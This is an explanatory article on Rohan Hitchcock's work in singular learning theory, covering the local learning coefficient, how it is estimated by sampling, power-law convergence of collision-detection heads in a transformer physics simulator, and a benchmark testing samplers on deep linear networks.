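# Rohan Hitchcock on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

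## Who is Rohan Hitchcock, and what theory does the work build on?

Rohan Hitchcock is a machine-learning researcher who came to the subject from pure mathematics. Since 2025, Hitchcock has published papers on the loss landscape, the surface formed by a neural network's loss over all possible settings of its parameters. This research examines how the landscape relates to what the network learns, and whether researchers can measure its shape reliably. It is part of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions.

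The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who has done much to bring SLT into AI safety, lists Hitchcock's master's thesis, *Differentiation, Division and the Bicategory of Landau-Ginzburg Models*, under October 2022 on a personal website, The Rising Sea. In mathematics, Landau-Ginzburg models are functions studied through their critical points, and SLT is also about critical points. Hitchcock's PhD was more applied. On its page *Rohan Hitchcock*, the University of Melbourne names Jonathan Manton as supervisor and gives the thesis title as *Beyond the Black Box: Developing physically informed ML architectures for accelerating particle based models*. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, funded the work through its AI for Missions PhD programme. The PhD topic explains the subject of the first paper, *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator*, in which Hitchcock,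 Delaney and colleagues (2025) trained a network to simulate particles and found parts of it that had learned to detect collisions.

Hitchcock's link to AI safety is through Timaeus, a research organisation whose research director is Murfet. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) lists Hitchcock as an active collaborator. In 2026 the Timaeus team joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research first called Sequent. The revised version of *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), a benchmark for samplers, gives Resolution as the affiliation of both authors and notes that Hitchcock did the work as a PhD candidate at Melbourne and CSIRO.

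### Degenerate minima and the local learning coefficient

Much of classical statistics concerns models in which every change of parameter changes the predictions. In these models, the loss is bowl-shaped near the best parameter, and as data accumulate, the posterior (the probability distribution over parameters given the data) concentrates there and becomes approximately Gaussian. Neural networks violate this assumption. Murfet gave Filan the standard example in a May 2024 podcast interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Many networks use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change what the network computes.

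Murfet regards that symmetry as rather boring, since every such network has it. The interesting freedom varies from one solution to another. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output, so a solution that doesn't use the unit has freedom that a solution using it lacks. A minimum with this kind of freedom is degenerate, meaning that the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) is singular there, so the loss is flat to second order in some directions.

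One way to measure a minimum's degeneracy is to consider the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimal loss, and see how quickly that volume shrinks as ε decreases.

With a single parameter w and loss w², the almost-optimal parameters run from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). With loss w⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the interval around the flatter minimum is ten times longer. When ε is ten thousand times smaller, the lengths are 0.0002 and 0.02, and it is a hundred times longer. The exponent of ε sets how fast the interval shrinks as ε does. This exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum.

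Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, took the general law from Watanabe and adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single parameter. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where V is the volume, λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity, which is often 1. At a non-degenerate minimum in d dimensions λ is always d/2, and only the constant c, which depends on the curvature, distinguishes one such minimum from another. At a degenerate one the usual curvature formula fails outright, because it divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant and the determinant is zero.

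In the Filan interview, Murfet gives the example of a loss with ten parameters that is a sum of only eight squares near its minimum. The loss doesn't change along the other two directions, so the LLC is 8/2 = 4, whereas a sum of ten squares would have an LLC of 5. The sum of squares is a good first picture, although real networks have messier minima. Lau and colleagues, for example, draw the surface w₁²w₂⁴, which has two parameters but an LLC of 1/4.

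The LLC can also be interpreted in terms of information. Halving an already small tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying a parameter to twice the precision takes λ extra bits. In that sense the LLC measures complexity, which depends on the data and on how the model uses its parameters, but hardly at all on how many it has. Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as one would want from any measure of what a network does rather than how it is written down.

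The Bayesian part of the theory explains why the exponent should matter for learning. Write L for the average loss over n training examples. The posterior weight of a small region around a minimum w* depends on its free energy, and a lower free energy means more weight. For large n,

free energy ≈ n · L(w*) + λ · log n

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards degeneracy. Because n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters more as the amount of data increases. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another's but an LLC 10 lower. With 10,000 examples, its accuracy penalty is 10 higher and its complexity penalty is about 92 lower, so this simpler solution has nearly all the posterior weight. The two differences are equal at roughly 117,000 examples, and beyond that the posterior moves to the more accurate and more complex solution. SLT researchers call such a jump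 a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network of any size. The only general exact method is an algebraic procedure, the resolution of singularities, and it is intractable for most models. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the LLC by sampling. They start at the trained parameter w*, draw many parameters from the posterior nearby, and compute

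estimate = nβ × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at w*)

Here β is an inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the data concentrate the samples near low loss, and its recommended value in the theory is β = 1/log n. The one-parameter examples show why the formula works. If one samples w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²), the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, its average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. Samples spread further around the flatter minimum, but their average loss is lower.

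For a network trained on n = 1,000,000 examples, log n is about 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. An average excess loss of 0.01 then gives an estimate of about 724. Because the multiplier is so large, an error of only 0.001 in the sampler's average loss moves the estimate by about 72.

So nearly everything depends on the sampler. The usual choice is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with noise added. At each step the algorithm takes a small random batch of data and changes the parameters by

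(s/2) × [nβ × (average gradient of the log-likelihood on the batch) + γ(w* − w)] + √s × (Gaussian noise)

The gradient term pushes the parameters towards lower loss, as in training. The term with γ pulls them back towards the starting point, so that the sampler explores only one neighbourhood. The noise keeps the sampler from settling. The step size s controls both the length of the move and the amount of noise.

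Each step takes about as much compute as a training step, which makes the method feasible on large networks, though a reliable average may require many steps. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a rival measure of local volume partly for this reason, noting that SGLD-based estimators need many epochs (passes through the data) to equilibrate.

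The theory does not fully cover how the LLC is estimated in practice. The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network halfway through training is not at one. The sampler may then move toward lower loss, and the estimate can even be negative. A stronger pull back toward its starting point limits this, but makes the result depend on the strength of the pull. Watanabe also proved that the estimator is right on average as n goes to infinity, but his proof assumes a posterior confined to a bounded region, and the pull does not strictly confine the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that their own experiments fall outside the theorem for this reason. They built their benchmark from networks whose LLC mathematicians can calculate exactly, so that a sampler's estimates can be checked against the true values.

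Even so, the estimates are sensible in ordinary use. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR10 picture dataset with different training settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. Practitioners already knew that these settings favour networks that do well on new data. Most runs ended with a training loss close to zero, so the training loss alone could not have distinguished them.

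### What developmental interpretability claims

In 2023, Van Wingerden and colleagues proposed studying how a network develops during training, whereas most interpretability research studies the finished network. Their central claim was that phase transitions organise learning, meaning that a network acquires its internal structures in fairly distinct steps and each step leaves a trace in the geometry of the loss. They hoped that detecting and understanding those steps might let researchers develop evaluations that catch dangerous capabilities or values while these are still forming. They acknowledged that, although phase transitions do occur in training, nobody knew how common they were or whether the structures that matter for safety form in this way.

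Hitchcock's papers start from results such as those of Zhongtian Chen and colleagues, who in 2023 studied a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions. They distinguished two kinds of transition that people tend to confuse. A dynamical transition occurs during training, typically as a plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop. A Bayesian transition is a jump of the posterior from one region to another as n grows. A commenter in the discussion under the Timaeus announcement explained how the LLC connects them. When training moves from one critical point to another of lower loss, the move corresponds to a Bayesian transition for large enough n, provided the second point has the higher LLC. One can check this condition by estimating the LLC, and Chen and colleagues did so in the toy model. The same commenter conceded that Bayesian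 transitions in non-toy networks were not yet established.

In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues moved to larger models, transformers (the architecture behind language models) of about three million parameters. They tracked the LLC through training and studied how in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes later, emerges. Carroll, a co-author, summarised the finding as development in discrete, interpretable stages, which the team found by probing the local geometry without knowing in advance what to look for. Murfet spoke of four or five stages, most of them hard to see in the loss curve, and told Filan that without the other evidence, reading the curve's small bumps "would feel like tea leaf reading". I find this the most persuasive of the early results because the LLC picked out stages that the loss curve largely missed.

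George Wang and colleagues then narrowed the measurement to single attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a transformer. In their refined LLC, the sampler varies only the chosen head's weights and keeps the rest of the network fixed, so each head has its own curve over training. Researchers can also change the dataset to measure how degenerate the head is with respect to a particular kind of data, such as computer code. This version of the LLC is the most useful for a question like Hitchcock's, about when a particular head learns a particular task.

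This work is now some years old, and the field has moved on. In a review of 2024, the Timaeus team reported that they had scaled key SLT techniques to models with billions of parameters, according to a summary on Murfet's Alignment Forum page. Researchers have since looked beyond the LLC to susceptibilities, which measure how a network responds to small changes in its training data. Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced these for language models in 2025. The field's ambitions have also become more specific. In their plans, the founders of Resolution described SLT as a possible way to find the "knobs", the moments in training when an intervention would best influence a model's behaviour, but they did not expect it to show how to set them.

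### Does a Bayesian theory apply to gradient descent?

In SLT, learning means that a probability distribution over parameters shifts as data arrive. Large networks are instead trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows a single path through the landscape, and a theorem about where the posterior concentrates need not imply anything about where that path leads. Murfet acknowledged this when Filan asked about the stages in transformers, describing the move from Bayesian learning to training as a prediction one might make if the two processes are similar, which did not yet have a rigorous justification.

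The best-known critique of SLT on the Alignment Forum, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), makes a slightly different argument, that SLT does not explain generalisation, the ability of networks to do well on data they have not seen. A network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of digits could fit them with many functions that fail on new images, yet it tends to find one that works. Skalse attributes this to the mapping from parameters to functions, which favours simple functions, and holds that SLT abstracts away from that mapping. Skalse also constructed a small polynomial model that meets all of SLT's assumptions and still favours the wrong answer. Several commenters thought the example pathological, and Skalse agreed, but its purpose was to show that the theorems alone do not guarantee good generalisation.

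Murfet replied that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all, but doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on the data people care about. Murfet granted that some popular accounts had blurred these two questions. On this view, the value of SLT for now lies in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse also expected it to be useful there. Hitchcock's papers fall within that area, so the dispute over generalisation mostly doesn't affect them.

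Skalse was fairly relaxed about the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD, perhaps because of having co-written *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021). Others in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* were more worried. One argued that without a sharp distinction between SGD and sampling, there is no way to explain why networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers when a general solution exists. A related worry is that the free energy formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in models with very many parameters, the error at realistic dataset sizes could be enormous.

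Theorists have since narrowed the gap. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which degenerate regions of the landscape determine how easily the parameters can spread. They find that, under reasonable settings, the distribution SGD settles into locally is effectively a tempered posterior, corrected for which regions SGD can reach. The result applies only to plain SGD late in training, and only if such a distribution exists. It doesn't cover the early and middle parts of training, where most of the stages in developmental interpretability occur.

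Hitchcock's own answer is more modest and, I think, harder to refute. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) build a posterior, which they call the local Bayesian model, around whatever parameter training has reached. They use it to probe the landscape around that checkpoint. This doesn't require SGD to sample from the posterior, and experiments can test whether the probe is informative. An LLC measured this way describes the geometry at a checkpoint however the network got there, but explaining why training went on to the next stage still requires some link between SGD and Bayesian inference.

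Hitchcock and colleagues tested the probe on percolation. They filled each site of a 16 × 16 grid at random with probability h, and kept only the grids in which filled sites formed a connected path from bottom to top. They trained a transformer of 15 million parameters to predict such grids site by site, for values of h between 0.35 and 0.6. Using samples from the local posterior, they estimated how the loss responds to a small change in h, and isolated the contribution of critical sites, those that must be filled for a path to exist. The result suggested that the network learns percolation more readily from sparser grids. When they retrained it, it did learn to produce connected paths faster on data weighted towards low h, and more slowly on data weighted towards high h. Simpler diagnostics, such as the loss itself or the size of its gradient, did not predict this as clearly.

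In this case, a quantity from a Bayesian calculation correctly predicted how ordinary training would respond to a change of data. This was a single prediction on a synthetic system, and Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically study how much the susceptibilities depend on the sampler's settings.

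## What did the physics simulator experiment find?

Before the percolation study, Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer to simulate colliding particles and tracked how its attention heads developed. They released the paper in April 2025 and presented it at XAI4Science, a workshop at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. As a head learns to detect collisions, a simple statistic of its behaviour usually begins to follow a power law, a curve of the form t^(−α) that falls more and more slowly as the training step t grows. The head's LLC levels off over the same period.

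### The simulator and the measurements

The simulator models 64 identical particles, each one unit across, in a two-dimensional box 28 units wide and 14 high. They fall under gravity and bounce off the walls and each other. Particles that overlap push each other apart like a damped spring, so each bounce loses energy, and after about five seconds most of the motion has died away. The network is given the position and velocity of every particle and has to predict the state 0.005 seconds later. Gravity is part of the fixed update rule, so the network only needs to supply the acceleration from collisions.

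Here attention moves information between particles instead of pieces of text. Each particle has its own vector, and an attention head passes information from particle j to particle i, weighted by an attention score. The rest of the network processes each particle separately, so one particle's position can affect the prediction for another only through attention. A head can leave some of its attention unassigned, which is useful when a particle isn't touching anything.

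The network has four blocks of eight heads. Hitchcock and colleagues trained it five times, for 64,000 steps each, and never showed it the same example twice. When they fed the trained networks their own output for 1,000 steps, the simulations looked realistic. The simulations' total energy was stable and on average close to that of a conventional simulator.

They classified the heads by a collision detection score, which is the average attention a head assigns within a small fixed radius of the particle it is updating. The score runs from 0, when none of the head's attention goes to nearby particles, to 1, when all of it does.

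To follow a head through training they used the attention-distance correlation,

c = average over all pairs i ≠ j of corr(distance between i and j, attention from i to j)

where each correlation is taken across the states in the data. A head that favours nearby particles has a negative c, so they plotted its absolute value. For the geometry, they used the refined LLC, which covers one head at a time, from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025).

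### Collision detection heads

By the end of training, one large cluster of heads scored about 0.95. Hitchcock and colleagues call these true collision detection heads. Another large cluster scored near zero. Several small clusters scored between about 0.3 and 0.8, and these partial heads detect collisions only in some circumstances. For example, one that scored 0.78 seems to work only when the particles have settled. Every run produced both true and partial heads, and they appeared in every block except the first. Even the true heads behave oddly for some particles, often those near the top of the box, and Hitchcock and colleagues have no good explanation.

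As a head gets better at finding collisions, |c| falls, probably because a head that attends only to particles in contact treats all larger distances alike, and few pairs are in contact at any moment. The late part of this decline is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, as a power law would be. Hitchcock and colleagues give fits for 44 heads, with exponents from about 0.05 to 0.85. Six collision detection heads were exceptions. In three of them |c| rose, and the other three showed no clear power law. Four of the six were in the same block of the same run. Only heads with collision detection behaviour followed a power law, which is the best evidence that the pattern is related to learning to detect collisions.

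The fits are less secure. Hitchcock and colleagues chose the straight sections by inspecting the plots, and none covers a fivefold range of training steps. One section with an exponent of 0.78 runs from step 4,864 to step 5,734. Over such short ranges, a logarithmic curve would look much the same. The LLC results also cover fewer heads, because no single set of sampler settings worked for every head at every checkpoint.

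One head changed type during training. From step 4,352 to step 12,032 it was a partial head, which detected collisions only near the floor of the box. |c| fell as t^(−0.32), from about 0.30 to 0.22, and the LLC plateaued briefly. From step 14,976 to the end of training it was a true head, which detected collisions almost everywhere. |c| then fell more slowly, as t^(−0.08), from about 0.21 to 0.19, and the LLC settled at a higher level. Heads whose |c| followed a single power law didn't show the earlier plateau in the LLC.

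### Why degeneracy can produce a power law

The proposed explanation starts from gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the parameters move continuously downhill at a speed equal to the slope. Suppose the only parameter, x, starts at 1 and the loss is x². The slope is 2x, so the distance to the minimum shrinks as e^(−2t), halving about every 0.35 units of time.

If the loss is x⁴ instead, the slope is 4x³, and the solution is x = 1/√(8t + 1), which shrinks as t^(−1/2) for large t. The first halving of x takes 0.375 units of time, the second 1.5 and the third 6. Each takes four times as long as the one before because the slope nearly vanishes close to the minimum.

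The Łojasiewicz exponent, named after the mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz, extends this to many parameters. It is the smallest θ, at least 1/2 and less than 1, for which some constant C satisfies

size of the gradient ≥ C · (loss − minimal loss)^θ

everywhere near the minimum. For x², the gradient has size 2|x| = 2(x²)^(1/2), so θ is 1/2. For x⁴ it is 4|x|³ = 4(x⁴)^(3/4), so θ is 3/4. When θ is 1/2, gradient flow converges exponentially. When θ is larger, the theorem guarantees only a power law, with exponent

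α = (1 − θ)/(2θ − 1)

which for θ = 3/4 gives 1/2, as in the example. A similar bound holds for any sufficiently smooth quantity computed from the parameters. This is why a degenerate minimum could show up in a statistic such as c.

Power-law convergence requires a more severe degeneracy than flat directions alone, like that of x⁴. The earlier ten-parameter loss, a sum of eight squares, has a degenerate minimum, but gradient flow still converges exponentially because the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from the flat set. Mathematicians call such functions Morse-Bott.

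### Does an "effective potential" govern the heads?

Hitchcock and colleagues infer from the power laws and the LLC plateaus that degenerate critical points govern how a collision detection head develops. They call the local landscape around such a point an "effective potential", and suggest that the head that changed type moved from one potential to another. They expect something similar in other networks, since all non-trivial networks have degenerate loss landscapes.

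The theorem doesn't quite apply to the experiment. It is about gradient flow, whereas Hitchcock and colleagues trained on random batches of data with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps. They acknowledge this by hypothesising a stochastic version of the result. The theorem also concerns how far a quantity is from its final value. The fitted curves have |c| itself falling to zero, but a head that attends to touching particles should end with a nonzero correlation. One therefore can't convert the fitted exponents into Łojasiewicz exponents to work out how degenerate the minimum is.

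The LLC doesn't settle the matter either. With one parameter, a flatter minimum has a lower LLC and slower convergence. But in the head that changed type, convergence was slower in the later phase and the LLC was higher. This can happen with several parameters because the LLC adds up contributions from all directions, while the slowest direction sets the rate of convergence. For example, a loss of x⁶ + y² + z² has a higher LLC than x⁴ (7/6 against 1/4), yet gradient flow converges more slowly on it. So the two measurements are compatible, but neither can be predicted from the other, and Hitchcock and colleagues note that mathematicians don't fully understand how they are related.

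An apparent power law can also arise without this kind of degeneracy. If a head learns many small things, each at its own exponential rate, their sum can resemble a power law for a long time. All the evidence for the effective potential is correlational. A direct test would be to make a head's landscape more or less degenerate and check whether the speed of convergence changes as predicted.

The comparison with phase transitions in physics is looser still. When a magnet is heated to its critical temperature, its magnetisation falls continuously to zero, which physicists call a second-order transition. Hitchcock and colleagues analyse a simplified model of a magnet in which every part interacts equally with every other. Close to the critical temperature, the model's magnetisation is proportional to the square root of the remaining temperature difference. They show that this law comes from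 the same kind of degenerate critical point as the slow convergence on x⁴.

But the model magnet's power law describes what happens as the temperature varies, while the simulator's is in training time, with nothing being varied. Hitchcock and colleagues also point out that the calculation for the magnet assumes isolated critical points, which neural networks generally don't have. Their later percolation system does have a genuine phase transition, when the probability of filling a site is about 0.593 on an infinite grid, but they saw nothing special in the susceptibilities near this value. They think the 16 × 16 grid was probably too small, and they hadn't designed the experiment to look for such effects.

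### Does early training matter more?

Hitchcock and colleagues argue that if structures converge as power laws, those that form early will be much better formed by the end of training than those that form late. They give the example of an error that shrinks as 1/t, so that halving it takes twice as much training. Developers who want to encourage good structures or prevent bad ones should therefore pay particular attention to early training.

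The measured exponents are mostly much smaller than 1, which weakens the argument. Among the heads whose power law lasted to the end of training, the median exponent is about 0.18. If a structure's error shrank at that rate, doubling the training time would reduce the error by about 11%, so starting early would help only a little.

Early structure could still matter because later structure is built on it. Hitchcock and colleagues explicitly left out this possibility by studying each head in isolation. *Lost but not erased* (2026) offers some support for it. The paper reports that neural speech models reproduce the lasting effects of early language exposure seen in international adoptees, even though the models' capacity to learn stays fixed. It proposes that later learning comes to depend on the early structure. This explanation would apply however fast that structure converged.

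Other early structures disappear. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a language model of 11.5 million parameters on web text. By step 925 it had learned to match pronouns to names, continuing "Sue cried because" with "she", and scored 0.94 on unseen sentences of this kind. By step 3,500 of the same run it scored close to zero. The evidence for the rule was still in the data, but a general preference for "he" had grown stronger and displaced the rule. On a corpus of children's stories, where the rule had much more support, it survived. The same rise and fall appeared in small public models but not in those with about 410 million parameters or more. Whether a structure lasts can therefore depend more on how often the data support it than on how early it forms.

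The best time to start safety training seems to depend on how people use the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and began adding safety material, such as refusals and rewritten harmful text, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the material was added from 20% or 60%. With a search procedure that discards continuations the model is likely to flag as harmful, starting at 0% worked best. These results don't isolate the effect of timing, because an earlier start also meant more safety material in total, but they do count against a simple rule that earlier is better.

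### Can fine-tuning change the structures?

Hitchcock and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, is unlikely to change the model's computational structures much, because these develop slowly and fine-tuning is a small part of total training. But they add that fine-tuning has a different loss landscape, so the question needs more study.

Slow convergence within one landscape is weak evidence of what happens when the data and the loss change. Even without such a change, the head that switched from partial to true detection did so in fewer than 3,000 of the 64,000 steps, so replacing a structure may be fast even if refining it is slow.

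Research on language models gives the claim partial support. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to what they were without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. The heads behind this behaviour existed before fine-tuning, and copying their query and output weights from the base model into the fine-tuned one barely changed how often it abandoned correct answers.

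Yet fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such hints, made it give in to them in chat format about as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. This changed the behaviour a great deal but hardly changed the structure. If this is typical, a developer can't infer that a behaviour will persist just because the structure supporting it does.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict the claim. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on worked solutions and mapped the heads active on hard problems every 100 steps. Many heads that were inactive in the base model became active, about half of them by step 100, and most stayed active. Disabling about ten of them sharply lowered benchmark scores, often to near zero. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, changed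 far fewer heads.

The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a new structure. Park and colleagues call a head emergent if it belongs to the circuit they find after fine-tuning but not the one before. Such a head might have learned a new computation, or it might already have been able to perform one that the base model rarely used on those problems. Either way, fine-tuning quickly changed which components the model relied on, so the slow convergence of collision detection heads is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning can do.

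### Can head dynamics reveal a structure before the LLC does?

In the head that changed type, the power law became clear well before the LLC reached its plateau, and the change in slope marked the transition more sharply than the LLC did. Hitchcock and colleagues conclude that tracking the dynamics of a network's components may reveal emerging structures earlier than the LLC can. Their correlation also takes much less computation because it needs no posterior sampling.

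But they could define it only because they already knew that collisions depend on distance. Researchers can't define such a statistic for a structure nobody has anticipated, whereas they can use the LLC without guessing what a head is learning. A power law also takes a stretch of training to recognise, so some of the apparent lead is visible only in hindsight.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) gives stronger evidence that components can provide early warning. In six language models held out from the fitting, a single attention score at step 512, 0.36% of the way through training, predicted when a later capability would emerge, with a median error of 12.8%. The capability had not yet begun to appear at that step. The accuracy depended heavily on which attention head was used. In a check, 200 random heads gave an error of 42.5%, no better than guessing, while a head known to be a causal precursor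 of the capability gave 8.7%.

In their 2026 work on the particle simulator, Hitchcock and colleagues used their knowledge of the task to define a small shift in the data towards states with more or stronger collisions, as measured by the total force of all collisions in a state. They then used posterior sampling to estimate how the loss would respond to this shift if only the attention heads could vary. Early in training, the shift would have raised the expected loss. Later it would have lowered it, and the sign changed just as the network's error on colliding particles was dropping fast. The same measurement on the whole network stayed flat.

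This ties the heads to the network's performance, whereas the collision detection score measures only where a head attends. The sign changed at the same time as the error fell, so it gave no advance warning. But the method makes it easier to look for several structures at once, because most of the computation is in the sampling, and researchers can test many physical quantities on the same samples.

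## How can a sampler be tested when the true geometry is unknown?

For most networks, researchers have nothing to check an LLC estimate against. Lau and colleagues, for example, could only compare their image classifier's estimates with one another. If a sampler's error changes as the network trains, the estimated LLC could plateau while the true LLC is still changing.

Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that the existing theorems on SGLD's convergence to the posterior don't cover networks like these, so they instead test samplers on the benchmark of networks with known LLCs. They released it in July 2025 and have since revised it, mainly by changing how they choose the test networks.

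### Why the convergence proofs fail

The usual proofs are about global convergence. They show that, with enough steps of a small enough size, the sampler visits every region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. Mathematicians have to rule out the possibility that the sampler runs off to infinity, so they limit how steep the log-posterior can get. In a 2015 analysis of SGLD, Yee Whye Teh and colleagues required a function V, at least 1 everywhere and with bounded second derivatives, such that

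|∇V(w)|² + |∇log π(w)|² ≤ C · V(w) for all w

where π is the posterior density and C is a constant. Because its second derivatives are bounded, V can grow no faster than the square of the distance from the origin, so the gradient of log π can grow no faster than the distance itself. Other proofs require the gradient to be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. This also limits it to linear growth.

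Deep linear networks (DLNs) exceed this limit. A DLN multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinearity in between. With N layers, each entry of the product W_N···W_1 is a sum of terms that contain one weight from every layer, so it is a polynomial of degree N. The squared error then has degree 2N and its gradient has degree 2N − 1, which is linear only if N = 1, the case of ordinary linear regression. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the highest-degree terms cancel with probability zero when the inputs come from a continuous distribution. The pull towards the starting point doesn't bring the gradient back within the limit, because it grows only linearly.

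The problem affects the samplers themselves as well as the proofs. One example is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which is SGLD with the gradient computed on all the data. If the loss is w⁴ and we leave out the noise, a step size of 0.01 means that each step subtracts 0.01 times the gradient 4w³. From w = 1 the sampler moves to 0.96, but from w = 10 it moves to −30, then to 1,050, then to about −46 million. With a loss of w², the same rule shrinks w by 2% per step from any starting point. For w⁴, every step from beyond about 7 in either direction overshoots to a point even further from zero, and Gaussian noise will eventually carry the sampler that far. A smaller step size makes this rarer but still possible.

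Gareth Roberts and Richard Tweedie showed in 1996 that the algorithm can escape to infinity even when the continuous process it approximates converges exponentially fast. In 2011, Martin Hutzenthaler, Arnulf Jentzen and Peter Kloeden proved that when gradients grow faster than linearly, the average error of this kind of step-by-step approximation goes to infinity as the steps get smaller, even over a fixed time, because rare runs produce enormous errors. Mathematicians have since designed "tamed" samplers that shrink very large gradient steps, but standard SGLD doesn't do this.

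Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the assumptions behind global convergence are unlikely to be compatible with degeneracy in general. They prove this only for DLNs, and it isn't true of every degenerate loss. With two parameters x and y, the loss x² is degenerate because it doesn't depend on y, but its gradient grows only linearly. The proofs fail because of how the loss behaves far from the minimum, while degeneracy concerns its shape nearby. In a DLN, multiplying layers together causes both the degeneracy and the behavior far from the minimum. Other deep networks also multiply weights from successive layers, so the suggestion is plausible for them too.

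### Testing the sampler locally

Estimating an LLC doesn't require global convergence. Reordering the ten hidden units of a small layer gives 10! = 3,628,800 parameter settings that compute the same function, and a global sampler would have to visit the neighbourhoods of all of them. To learn the geometry around one checkpoint, a researcher only needs to sample the neighbourhood of that checkpoint.

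Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore ask whether a sampler that starts at a minimum recovers a known property of the landscape there. The LLC is a natural choice because it describes the region the sampler is supposed to explore. Standard test functions for optimisers, such as the Rastrigin and Ackley functions, are less useful here. They have many separate minima but mostly lack degeneracy.

A correct LLC estimate doesn't prove that the sampling is correct, however. The estimate uses only the average loss of the samples, so in the earlier ten-parameter example, a sampler that never moved along the two flat directions could still give the right answer, 4. This matters for susceptibilities, which researchers compute from the same kind of samples, because they also depend on how other quantities vary across the samples.

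### A network whose LLC is known

The test needs networks that are large and degenerate but simple enough for mathematicians to calculate the LLC, and very few models qualify. Lau and colleagues describe DLNs as the most realistic setting with known values, which come from a formula that the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), a later paper by Aoyagi, covers linear networks that also add a constant at each layer. A DLN can only compute a linear function, however many layers it has, but its landscape is degenerate because many different sets of matrices have the same product.

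Aoyagi's formula is complicated. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, showed that it amounts to

lowest LLC = ½ × (number of parameters − dimension of the largest family of solutions)

where a solution is any parameter setting that gives the correct product. The difference in brackets is the codimension of the family. If a network has more layers than each layer has units, and the correct product is zero, the codimension is d(d + 1)/2 for layers of width d, whatever the depth. A network with 200 layers of width 100 has two million parameters, but its lowest LLC is only 2,525. A non-degenerate minimum with that many parameters would have an LLC of one million.

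The smallest interesting case has two layers, W₁ and W₂, each a 2 × 2 matrix, whose product W₂W₁ should be zero. It has eight parameters, and the loss is the sum of the squares of the product's four entries. The solutions form three families. In the first, W₁ is zero and W₂ is arbitrary, so the family has dimension 4 and codimension 4. In the second, W₂ is zero and W₁ is arbitrary, which gives the same dimension and codimension. In the third, neither matrix is invertible and W₂ sends every output of W₁ to zero. W₁ then has three free parameters and W₂ has two more, so this family has dimension 5 and codimension 3.

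Suppose first that W₁ is the identity matrix and W₂ is zero. Near this point W₁ stays invertible, so the product is small only when all four entries of W₂ are small. The loss behaves like a sum of four squares, so the LLC is 4/2 = 2.

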